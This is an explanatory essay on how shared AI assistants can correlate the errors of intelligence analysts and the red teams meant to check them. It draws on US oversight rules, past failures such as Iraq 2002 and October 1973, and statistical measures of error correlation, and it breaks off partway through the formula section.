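# Correlated Errors Between Intelligence Analysts and AI Tools, and the Independence of Red-Teaming and Dissent

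## What independent judgement means in intelligence work, and where AI enters it

Intelligence agencies judge matters they can seldom observe directly, such as whether a foreign government means to attack its neighbour. To guard against error, they seek second opinions, for example from another agency or from a team told to challenge the draft. A second opinion helps only to the extent that the reviewer avoids the first analyst's mistakes. Agencies are now giving their analysts AI assistants, and the people who check a judgement may come to rely on the same assistant as those who wrote it.

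Suppose a government has moved troops to a border, and an analyst must judge whether it will invade within the month. She asks her agency's AI assistant to summarise the reporting and draft a key judgement, the main conclusion of an intelligence report. The draft describes the movement as an exercise, as most published commentary correctly described the last three deployments. The summary leaves out a minor report about field hospitals, which armies rarely set up on that scale for an exercise. The analyst edits the draft and passes it to a red team, which works in another building under a different chief. The red team asks the same assistant for the weakest points in the argument. The resulting list is sensible, including a vague date and a thin source on morale, but it also omits the field hospitals. The red team reports that the judgement stood up to challenge. The official who reads the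 result believes that two groups examined the question separately, but both relied on the same assistant, which left out the important evidence about field hospitals each time.

### Ways of asking for a second opinion

A red team is a group told to challenge a prevailing judgement or plan, often by taking an adversary's view. The hope is that people who reason from the other side's position will notice options that the authors, reasoning from their own, never considered. (Software companies use the same term for people who try to break into a system or provoke it into misbehaving, which is a different activity.)

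In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to argue against a judgement, whether or not they believe the argument. This catches errors by making the analysts who made the judgement defend steps they would otherwise have passed over. Authentic dissent is disagreement by someone who holds the contrary view. The dissenter usually has a reason for holding it, perhaps a source or experience that colleagues lack, and will keep pressing after a devil's advocate would have considered the job done. An AI assistant can write the devil's advocate's case in seconds, but it is much less clear what would count as authentic dissent by an AI.

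Agencies also practise competing analysis, in which separate organisations examine the same question and reach their own conclusions. If they disagree, the reader learns that the evidence supports more than one interpretation.

Structured analytic techniques (SATs) are written step-by-step procedures meant to expose the assumptions in a single analyst's reasoning and the alternatives to it. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits or contradicts each explanation, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. This stops the analyst from counting evidence in favour of a preferred explanation when it fits the rivals equally well. In the border case, troop trains fit both an exercise and an invasion, so they don't help the analyst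 choose between the two, while the field hospitals count against an exercise. But the technique only tests explanations against the evidence in the table. If the assistant supplied the list of evidence and left out the hospitals, an analyst could fill in every cell correctly and still get the wrong answer.

### The American rules

In the United States, the duty to look for alternatives is written into law. The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* gave the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, 180 days to set up a process for "alternative analysis", commonly called "red-team analysis". Under section 1017, the Director must make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry it out "as appropriate". That wording leaves much to discretion, and the section sets no conditions on who does the analysis or what they work from.

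Section 1019 requires stricter separation. The Director must assign someone to ensure that finished reports are objective and meet the standards of tradecraft, the profession's term for its working methods. That person regularly reviews reports, including for alternative analyses where appropriate, and may not help produce any of them. Under section 1020, the Director must also name an official to whom analysts in the Director's own office can bring complaints of bias or political pressure. The reviews continue, but according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, a December 2025 law removed the Director's duty to brief Congress on them each year and added a yearly survey of intelligence staff about analytic objectivity.

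Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, sets the working rules for analysts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued it in 2015 to replace a 2007 version. ODNI has since made technical amendments, the latest in June 2023, which concern annual training and the standing of its ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints. Congress made the training a legal requirement in 2022, but that provision expires in December 2027.

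Under the directive, analysts must consider contrary information and use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". This wording is broad enough to include structured techniques, but it doesn't name any. One of the directive's nine tradecraft standards is analysis of alternatives, which ODNI defines as systematically evaluating differing hypotheses. ODNI considers this particularly important when uncertainty is large or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. If two agencies differ significantly, analysts should tell the officials who read their work.

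Directive 203 does not require a reviewer to use different sources or tools from the author's. One of its standards even slightly encourages overlap in sources, because analysis should draw on all the relevant information available, and two analysts who follow that rule will have read much the same things.

### Three senses of independence

The word "independent" covers at least three properties here, and it is easy to secure one of them and assume the rest.

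Organisational independence is about whom one reports to. The American rules mostly provide for this kind: a reviewer with no hand in production, and an ombuds who holds no other post in ODNI. Evidential independence is about what one has read. Two analysts have it if their conclusions rest on different reports from different origins. Error independence is about results. Two judges have it when one's being wrong tells you nothing about whether the other is wrong, or in symbols:

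P(B is wrong | A is wrong) = P(B is wrong)

In a made-up example, an analyst gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a red team judging alone would also get 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, the red team will share about 4 of the analyst's mistakes (20 per cent of 20) and have a chance of catching the other 16. If the two draw on the same sources and habits, the team might still get 20 wrong overall but share 15 of the analyst's mistakes, leaving only 5 it could catch. A manager who looked only at their separate scores would see no change, but there is now more error correlation, the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same questions, or in the same direction, beyond what their separate error rates would produce by chance.

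Organisational independence does not guarantee error independence because a separate chain of command removes only one cause of shared mistakes, the wish to please a common superior. Teams under different chiefs may still depend on the same informant or have learned the same theory of how a regime behaves. In 2002, American agencies with separate heads joined in a mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Evidential independence comes closer to ensuring error independence, but it can also fail. Two people with different documents can make the same bad inference, for instance that a government will do what it did last time. People who have read identical files sometimes go wrong on different questions because they reason differently, so a red team drawn from the author's own agency can still be worth having.

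In the border case, the red team had full organisational independence. But it used the same assistant as the author, so it worked from the author's selection of evidence and had a good chance of making the same mistake.

### How developers train a language model

These assistants run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. An LLM is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, developers run text through the model, much of it from the public web and books, and have it predict each next word or piece of a word. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next words more probable. After trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, and it reproduces much of what its training text contained, including common mistakes.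 In the second stage, people write sample answers for the model to imitate, and raters compare alternative answers and mark the better one. Developers typically train a second system to predict those ratings, then adjust the model until its answers score well. They also train recent models heavily on problems whose answers can be checked, such as those in mathematics and programming, but a judgement about a foreign leader's intentions can rarely be checked in this way.

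A model's training text overlaps with the public record that analysts read, so the model may repeat a received view that the analyst already holds. The people who rate its answers during training reward those that look right to them, which will sometimes favour a familiar account over a correct one. An agency can connect the model to its classified files to add material from outside the public record, but if the analyst works from the same files, they share that material too. Opening a fresh session or telling the assistant to argue the opposite case changes its output without changing the model's weights.

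### What agencies say they do with AI

The CIA used AI for narrower tasks well before it spoke publicly about using it for drafting. Ewbank (2024), a former head of the agency's digital directorate, described its use for translation, transcription and sorting incoming content. Even sorting can affect evidential independence, because an analyst is unlikely to read what the software ranks near the bottom, and a red team working from the same queue is unlikely to read it either.

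On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described a larger plan at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, the agency will put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms to help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. They will also sort material and flag trends for people to review. Ellis said that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". The agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the coworkers will be in all of the agency's analytic platforms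 within two years.

That plan includes both drafting and checking. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays reporting by Politico, also lists both tasks, as drafting assessments and verifying findings. Comparing a draft with tradecraft standards is a kind of review. If one model does both jobs, the check may well miss an omission in the draft, and a single desk would then have the same arrangement as in the border case before any red team saw the paper. None of these accounts makes clear whether one model or several would do the work.

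Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, but accounts differ on how much of the work AI did. Defense One reports him saying that AI generated the report. The Decoder calls it "fully autonomous", and Semafor reports that it was written with no human involvement. The host's summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls it "AI-assisted". An analyst who rewrote an AI draft would have had a much better chance of catching its errors than one who only released it. Without the report or a description of how the agency produced it, the safer reading is that it was AI-assisted.

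Red teams have traditionally played the adversary, and at least one CIA tool does something similar. GZERO Media's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*, written before John Ratcliffe's confirmation as director in 2025, describes a chatbot that the agency had spent two years developing. Analysts talk to it as if it were a foreign president or prime minister. If an analyst consults the simulated president while drafting, and the red team later consults the same simulation, any misreading of the real president built into it will reach both.

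Ellis wants the CIA to use several AI suppliers. According to Defense One, he said that "the whims of a single company" must not limit what the agency does with AI. The Defense Department was then in dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump also criticised "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt advanced models from multiple vendors. The memorandum's stated concern is that a company could withdraw or alter a system that people depend on. It does not give correlated errors as a reason for using multiple vendors, and its one mention of red-teaming concerns the security of AI systems.

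Other parts of the memorandum could reduce variety. Agencies are to make AI technologies available across the whole national security enterprise where possible, and to set up joint exchanges of data and models for common tasks. Each agency might then have more models to choose from, but all the agencies would be choosing from the same set. That could weaken competing analysis, whose value comes from the differences between agencies. How much several vendors would help depends on whether their models fail on different questions, which would need to be tested.

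In a speech on 30 June, which the CIA published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) reported nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months and promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct". He also announced a drive to standardise data across the agency and integrate its holdings. This should help analysts find information, but it will probably also lead more of them to the same information. He said people would still decide which path to follow. In its report of the speech, Insurance Journal (2026) observed that the June memorandum had not directly specified how much human involvement the use of AI would require. The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence Vol. 70, No. 2 (Extracts, June 2026)* (2026), included an article by Debora Pfaff called "The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI".

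Statements from elsewhere are mostly about speed. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the cybersecurity chief at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, expects tasks that now take days or weeks to be finished "much faster" with AI. SCSP mentions ChatDIA, a Defense Intelligence Agency tool that technical staff can deploy with military commands in as little as three months. Britain's MI6 was already using AI in 2024, according to Semafor. At the SCSP event, former MI6 chief Sir Richard Moore talked about the shorter time between picking up battlefield information and acting on it.

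The rules on AI have not yet closed the gap in Directive 203. ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, but for analytic bias it refers readers back to Directive 203 and its implementing guidance, and Directive 203 does not mention AI. A standard that ODNI signed in December 2024 may be more useful in practice. Federal News Network reported that it sets out how agencies must cite open-source and commercial information, including AI-powered services. If the citations show that a judgement relied on such a service, a red team at least knows to look elsewhere. All such guidance may change, because the June memorandum orders agencies to bring their policies into line with it.

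Much of the rest is secret. The memorandum provides for a classified annex. In a records request, the ACLU complained that the public knew little about how the NSA's AI applications affected Americans (ACLU, 2024). When Jordan Lassiter asked the NSA for records on AI in data analysis, the agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any (Lassiter, *NSA for Records on the Use of AI Learning in Data Analysis*). In the statements described here, no official said which models analysts use for drafting or whether red teams get the same ones.

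## What past intelligence failures show about lost independence

Far more is public about some older intelligence failures, which official inquiries have described in detail. In several of these, judgements that looked independent shared a source or an assumption. The best documented failure concerned Iraq's weapons, and some agencies had put their disagreement in writing before the war.

### Iraq, 2002

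In October 2002, as the United States prepared for war, its intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, a judgement coordinated among them. They wrote that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and was again producing chemical weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no biological weapons, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991.

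President Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to explain the error. In 2005 it told him that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", as the Arms Control Association reported. The *Case Study* on Iraq gives the commission's account of what happened.

Almost all the agencies' information about the mobile biological plants came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who made it up. He had appeared at a German refugee centre in 1999, according to a CBS News report relayed by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. The commission blamed the Defense Department officers who collected his reports for never vetting him properly, and CIA analysts for giving his story too much weight because it fitted what they already believed. It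 also faulted senior officials for failing, in the weeks before the war, to tell policymakers about his flaws as a source.

The Curveball case also helps to explain circular reporting, in which one claim reaches a reader by several routes and looks like several claims. An informant talks to one officer, whose report goes out to several agencies. Each agency writes it up for its own readers, and an analyst who finds it in three papers takes it for a well-supported fact. Sometimes the claim comes back to the agency that first issued it, which then counts it as outside confirmation. The WMD Commission described a similar effect in the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence articles that the president receives each morning. Daily reports on one topic gave an impression of mounting evidence even when they all came from the same source. A reviewer has to trace each claim to its origin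 to detect this, because counting documents or agencies won't reveal it. Nearly all the claims about the mobile plants would have traced back to Curveball.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the commission found that Curveball had affected judgements even in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. Analysts who believed in the mobile plants presumably found other claims about Iraqi weapons easier to believe.

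Another informant's false information stayed in use after officials had discredited him. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had distributed his report and failed to make sure others stopped using it. The information appeared in the October estimate and then in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, almost a year after the official finding against the source. No common rule required agencies to recall such reports. An AI assistant that searches an agency's files could easily pick up a discredited claim in the same way, from any paper that had repeated it.

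The nuclear judgement rested mainly on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy in 2001. The CIA believed they were for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), which specialised in conventional weapons, advised that the tubes were very unlikely to be meant for rockets. This second opinion made the CIA's analysts more confident, but NGIC's two main rocket analysts had formed it without knowing the dimensions of Iraq's existing 81-millimetre rocket, which used tubes of the same size and material. The Department of Energy had published those dimensions in August 2001. One CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused in September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

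Almost every agency also assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, they had learned that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than any of them had estimated, and they did not want to be fooled again. The commission accepted that it was reasonable in 2002 to suspect hidden weapons. However, the suspicion had hardened until analysts were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had none and treating contrary evidence as deception. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story and suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports of the American agencies' disagreement, so the CIA was using the dissent to discount evidence that supported it.

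Two agencies dissented in the estimate. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, judged that the tubes could be made to work in centrifuges but were poorly suited to them. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make material for one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000. Energy noted that no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run so many. The estimate also treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of the purchase's importance, but an American manufacturer quoted Energy $19.27 for a less precise version.

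The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with Energy about the tubes. It was also the only agency to reject the larger conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

| | Were the tubes probably for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, DIA, NSA and the mapping and imagery agency | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes |
| State Department | No | No, or only to a limited extent |
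| Iraq Survey Group, after the war | No | No |

The Department of Energy avoided the other agencies' main mistake of misjudging the tubes, but still reached the same wrong conclusion about Iraq's nuclear programme. It relied on other evidence, including Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Africa. The uranium reports rested largely on forged documents, and no other agency had given them much weight.

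The CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes. But it also stressed that they agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, which did little to show what Iraq meant to do with them. In *What They Want to Hear* (2026), former CIA analyst Julia Curlee recalled that the claims about the tubes and the mobile plants reached the public while the dissents stayed classified.

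Dissent could damage an analyst's career. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) drew attention to two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. One analyst reported such doubts from Iraq in the summer and autumn of 2003, too late to affect the estimate, but colleagues could see that disagreeing might put their own positions at risk.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the pre-war judgements, and analysts all told it that pressure had not changed their conclusions. Curlee is harsher, arguing that the agencies failed to challenge what the White House wanted to hear. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because analysts who shared the administration's belief in the weapons would have felt little pressure to adopt it.

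### The surprise of October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies build up but judged war unlikely. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not fight until it had weapons able to strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis came to call this "the concept". Anyone who accepted it had to explain each troop movement as an exercise or a precaution.

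American agencies had their own satellites and informants, but they made much the same mistake as the Israelis. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023), published in a CIA journal, reproduces American documents from the time. They include a report of 3 October relaying a Syrian officer's claim that Syria was massing troops because it feared an Israeli attack. On the day the war began, a CIA bulletin still judged that an attack made little sense for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for the Syrian president. Analysts in both countries reasoned that a sensible leader would not start a war he was likely to lose, but President Sadat of Egypt was willing to fight a limited war for political ends. The United States and Israel also exchanged intelligence, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

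Three weeks later William Colby, the director of central intelligence, told Henry Kissinger that the failure had been mainly one of interpretation rather than missing facts. He ordered his staff to keep serious disagreement from being buried "by managerial fiat or the mechanism of reinforcing consensus". They tried a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, proposed adding a clearly labelled artificial dissent to estimates that passed unanimously year after year.

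Most of the managers Colby's staff consulted opposed a permanent arrangement. Some thought assigned advocates drift towards extreme positions because everyone knows they are playing a part. One officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an opposing case that the agencies had no basis for accepting. Several would allow a worst-case analysis when a mistake would have very serious consequences, but the managers generally preferred that drafters and their supervisors keep questioning one another's judgements. That was a weak response to the failure of October 1973, when people at every level had accepted the same interpretation.

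The staff noted in its own paper that the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have any effect. The agencies never created the office or a binding procedure, but Marchio believes the attempt helped prepare the way for later challenge groups.

After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small review department, commonly called the devil's advocate office, which could argue against the prevailing assessment and send its papers directly to senior decision-makers. The office still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and Israeli intelligence again failed to give effective warning.

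Israeli press accounts have credited the office with warnings in the preceding weeks, but their exact content is unclear. If the office wrote only that Hamas was less deterred than others believed, it had avoided part of the shared error, but commanders would have needed something closer to a forecast of a large ground attack to know what to prepare for. The prevailing assessment did not change, even though the office had permission to disagree and direct access to the most senior leaders.

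### A challenge from outside: Team B

A challenger can also be independent and wrong. In 1976 the CIA, then under George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts, who became known as Team B, write their own estimates of Soviet strategic forces using the same secret material as its analysts. The most famous panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims. Most of its members already thought the official estimates were too mild, and they accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did.

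Team B was organisationally independent of the CIA and did not share its outlook, but some of its judgements were badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had a working way to detect submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. Analysts later reasoned similarly about Iraq, taking a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

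The organisers had replaced one shared outlook with another, although Pipes's defenders can reasonably argue that someone needed to question the CIA's assumptions about Soviet intentions. A second opinion has to be reasonably accurate as well as different, because even random guesses would produce errors unrelated to the CIA's.

Curlee cites the estimates of Soviet strategic forces under Presidents Nixon and Ford as an example of indirect politicisation, in which officials make the desired answer clear without ordering anyone to give it. On that view, officials could also put pressure on analysts by inviting a hawkish second opinion.

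### The CIA's Red Cell

The CIA founded its Red Cell just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to think about threats in ways that its regular analysts might not. According to an account on the blog Isegoria, the agency handpicked members for their creativity and unusual thinking. They included junior and senior CIA analysts, an NSA analyst and a case officer, who recruits and handles informants. They wrote three-page memos, including "The View from Usama's Cave", which speculated about what Osama bin Laden might be thinking.

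Some senior analysts resented having the Red Cell's non-experts question their work, and others later admitted they had envied the group's freedom. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, made the more serious criticism that the early Red Cell was too male and too white, and therefore missed perspectives from the developing world. People chosen because they think unusually may still have similar backgrounds, and so the same gaps in knowledge.

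Robert Ovelmen became the group's co-chief immediately after the attacks and stayed until he retired. *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (The Cipher Brief, September 2026), which he wrote with two co-authors, draws on the group's experience and warns that the country could no longer "sit back and wait to be surprised". Former members can explain well what the group was for, but they also have a reason to think well of it. Its accuracy would be hard to establish in any case, because a memo written to provoke thought may be useful even if nothing in it comes true.

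### The closure and return of the Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, compares the long-term military strength of the United States and its rivals. It was small, with a dozen or so staff and about $20 million a year for research, according to *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), a defence of the office from the Washington think tank CNAS. It sent its findings directly to senior leaders so that the rest of the department could not block or soften them. CNAS credits it with recognising China's military ambitions in the 1990s, when most of Washington expected trade and diplomacy to make China a cooperative power.

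Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed on 13 March 2025. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* reports that he told officials to reassign its staff and cancel its contracts, and gave his deputy 30 days to plan a rebuilt office that matched his priorities. The Pentagon's spokesman said the decision would direct resources to the "most pressing national security challenges" while maintaining accountability and efficiency. In February, Senator Chuck Grassley had complained that the office was failing in its mission and wasting money. He had asked for information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007, which was a reasonable request because producing them was the office's main job.

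Critics thought the country was losing a rare source of unwelcome advice. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that the closure was at least partly political and cited a Pentagon social media post accusing the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". The post shows hostility towards the office, but not how much that hostility contributed to the decision. The office's influence had never been very secure. It often depended on the defence secretary's priorities and personal relationship with the director (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025).

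Hegseth restored the office in October 2025, with lower status and a smaller budget. The Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026), a historical list dated April, includes "Net Assessment" under "Former and Disestablished Positions", but this may refer to the old senior post rather than the restored office.

### The CIA's 2026 retractions

On 20 February 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 of the agency's intelligence products. The CIA (2026) said that they fell short of tradecraft standards and had not been "independent of political consideration". The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade. An internal review under the deputy director, Michael Ellis, reached the same conclusion. The agency released redacted versions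 of three, which covered women's role in white extremist recruitment, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic.

Critics sometimes underrate the agency's case. If CIA analysts and their reviewers shared a political outlook, the reviewers would have repeatedly missed the same slant in normal review, and perhaps only outsiders would have noticed it. Colby's staff had also wanted a way to challenge mutually reinforcing consensus from outside the intelligence agencies. One of the three released reports dates from July 2020, during President Trump's first term, so the complaint is hard to dismiss as being only about work done under Democratic administrations.

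Critics dispute whether the papers were faulty and whether the people who judged them were independent. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (2026), Joseph Stabile, a doctoral student who studies extremism, cited reports that former officials had found no bias or poor tradecraft in the released papers. He pointed out that Trump's own 2018 counterterrorism strategy had named two of the groups discussed in the paper on extremist recruitment. In 2025 a court sentenced Dallas Humber, an American woman, to 30 years in prison after she had done the kind of propaganda and recruitment work that the paper described. Stabile also questioned the composition of the advisory board, whose members include Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman known for attacking intelligence findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election.

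Curlee regards the retractions as part of a campaign against dissent. She links them to the removal of the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, the agencies' most senior analytic body. The council had concluded that Venezuela's government was not directing the gang Tren de Aragua into the United States, which weakened the administration's legal case. The chair refused to reconsider that judgement. The administration says it is restoring objectivity. Curlee concedes that Ratcliffe's separate review of the agencies' 2016 assessment of Russian interference found real problems, including a rushed timetable.

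There is too little public evidence to settle the argument about the 19 products. The CIA's announcement does not explain what was wrong with any particular report, and Stabile made a detailed case for only one. A report can also be right about a threat and still be slanted. Curlee proposes that Congress require a written reason for every retraction or substantive revision and require that any dissents be preserved, which would give both sides better evidence.

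The two sides have different concerns about correlated errors. The administration complains that analysts already leaned the same way, while Curlee warns that fear will make them do so, because people in every agency will learn which conclusions are safe.

### The limits of case evidence

Governments hold inquiries after disasters but seldom study successes, and this distorts the record. Suppose that agencies make 100 major judgements, 60 of which rely on an assumption that everyone shares. Ten judgements fail, including six that relied on a shared assumption. An inquiry into those ten would find a shared assumption in most of them and would probably blame it. But judgements with a shared assumption failed 10 per cent of the time (6 of 60), and so did the others (4 of 40). Investigators would have to study the 90 successes as well to discover this.

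Investigators also know how events turned out, and the WMD Commission called hindsight "an occupational hazard". By 2005 it was easy to see that the State Department's dissent was the one to heed, but officials in 2002 had to judge it without knowing the outcome. The same caution applies to the warnings credited to Israel's devil's advocate office. An office whose job is to disagree will sometimes be right by luck, so judging its record requires knowing how often it gave similar warnings in years when nothing happened.

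None of these failures was caused by an AI tool, so they apply to shared assistants only by analogy. The CIA first disclosed an AI-generated intelligence report in April 2026, which has left little time for a failure to occur and for investigators to publish their findings. The Iraq case is still a reason for concern, because claims from one man, Curveball, influenced many analysts who thought they had broader evidence. Investigators could trace those claims to him, but an error that an AI model learned from thousands of documents may not be traceable to any single source.

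## How shared sources create shared errors, and what that does to a second opinion

An analyst and an AI tool can come to share errors by at least five routes.

### Routes to a shared mistake

The public record is the broadest source of shared error. If published commentary has long treated a president's threats as bluff, both the analyst and the model will probably start from that view. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives overlapping training text as one possible reason why models from competing companies make similar forecasting errors. Spiro also suspects that models picked up existing human biases from such text, but the evidence is a comparison across only five topics that could not separate this explanation from others.

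Incoming reports are another shared source once the assistant can search the agency's files. A false report can mislead both the analyst and the model, however well they reason, and so can a gap in the files. If the agency has no source inside a ministry, the assistant has nothing from that ministry to search.

The people who rate answers for training can also favour familiar ones, especially on questions they can't check, such as whether a general would obey an order to attack. Companies that hire similar raters and give them similar instructions may produce models with similar biases, which is another of Spiro's untested explanations. Raters may also reward a model for admitting doubt, so the overall effect on intelligence questions is hard to guess.

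An analyst and an AI assistant that use the same method can make the same mistake even when their evidence differs. For example, both might expect a government to do what it did last time. Manuals on structured techniques are public, so a model that fills in an ACH table may well list the same hypotheses as an analyst who learned from those manuals.

Finally, the order of reading can create shared errors even when the analyst and the assistant have no common background. The assistant may make mistakes that the analyst would never have made alone, but if she reads its draft before forming a view, she will adopt some of them. A red team that reads the same draft can adopt them too, even if it never meets her.

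The right remedy depends on how the errors came to be shared. Giving the red team different documents would address errors that come from incoming reports, but not those that come from the ratings or the shared method. Having the analyst write down her own view before she opens the tool would help only with errors that come from the order of reading.

### What correlation does to two opinions

A common measure of error correlation between two judges is the phi coefficient, φ. It is 0 when their errors are independent, and 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same questions. If the judges are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

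P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the other term is the extra overlap due to correlation. When each judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the product is 4 per cent and the square root is 16 per cent, so every 0.1 of φ adds 1.6 percentage points of joint error. The table uses φ values of 0.41 and 0.60, from tests that compare the errors of AI models and people.

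| φ | Both wrong | Of the first judge's 20 errors in 100 questions, how many the second could catch | Chance that an agreed yes/no answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 | 94% |
| 0.41 | 10.6% | 9.4 | 87% |
| 0.60 | 13.6% | 6.4 | 84% |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 80% |

Two judges who both get a yes/no question wrong must have given the same answer, and the last column follows from this. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent, so when they agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68.

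The fall from 94 to 84 per cent means that the share of agreed answers that are wrong more than doubles, from about 6 per cent to about 16 per cent. The judges also agree more often, on 87 per cent of questions when φ is 0.60 compared with 68 per cent when their errors are independent. An official would therefore hear more often that the red team agrees, even though its agreement is less informative.

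If two judges have the same error rate, and one copies the other's answer on some fraction of the questions and judges the rest independently, φ equals that fraction. A φ of 0.41 therefore weakens a red team's check as much as if the team copied the analyst's answer on 41 per cent of questions and judged the rest independently.

The same reasoning applies to a shared assistant. Suppose the analyst, the red team and the assistant are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, and that the analyst and the red team each adopt the assistant's answer on half of all questions, chosen independently. Both follow it on a quarter of the questions, so φ between their errors is 0.25. The share of questions they both get wrong doubles from 4 to 8 per cent, although neither has seen the other's work.

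Independence is especially valuable when judges report something rare. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. After one positive flag, the probability of disease is only 6.5 per cent. A second flag raises it to 83 per cent if the errors are independent, but leaves it at 6.5 per cent if the AI system merely repeats the doctor's flag. The same reasoning applies to warnings of surprise attack, because most alarming troop movements do not end in war. An official who receives two warnings needs to know whether their errors are independent, which the number of warnings doesn't show.

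The formula for joint error is exact for any two judges, but its inputs are hard to find. They are averages over a set of questions with known answers. An analyst who is wrong on 20 per cent of election forecasts may do much better or worse at forecasting whether a government will test its first nuclear weapon, and φ may differ too. Many intelligence questions also have more than two possible answers, so two judges can be wrong in different ways. Their disagreement would then show that at least one of them is wrong.

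### How much extra judges add

An agency might try to make up for correlation by consulting more models. Suppose that k judges each estimate a number, such as a probability, and someone averages the estimates. Let σ² be the variance of each judge's error, which measures how widely it scatters, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The error of the average then has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. With n fully independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

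n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

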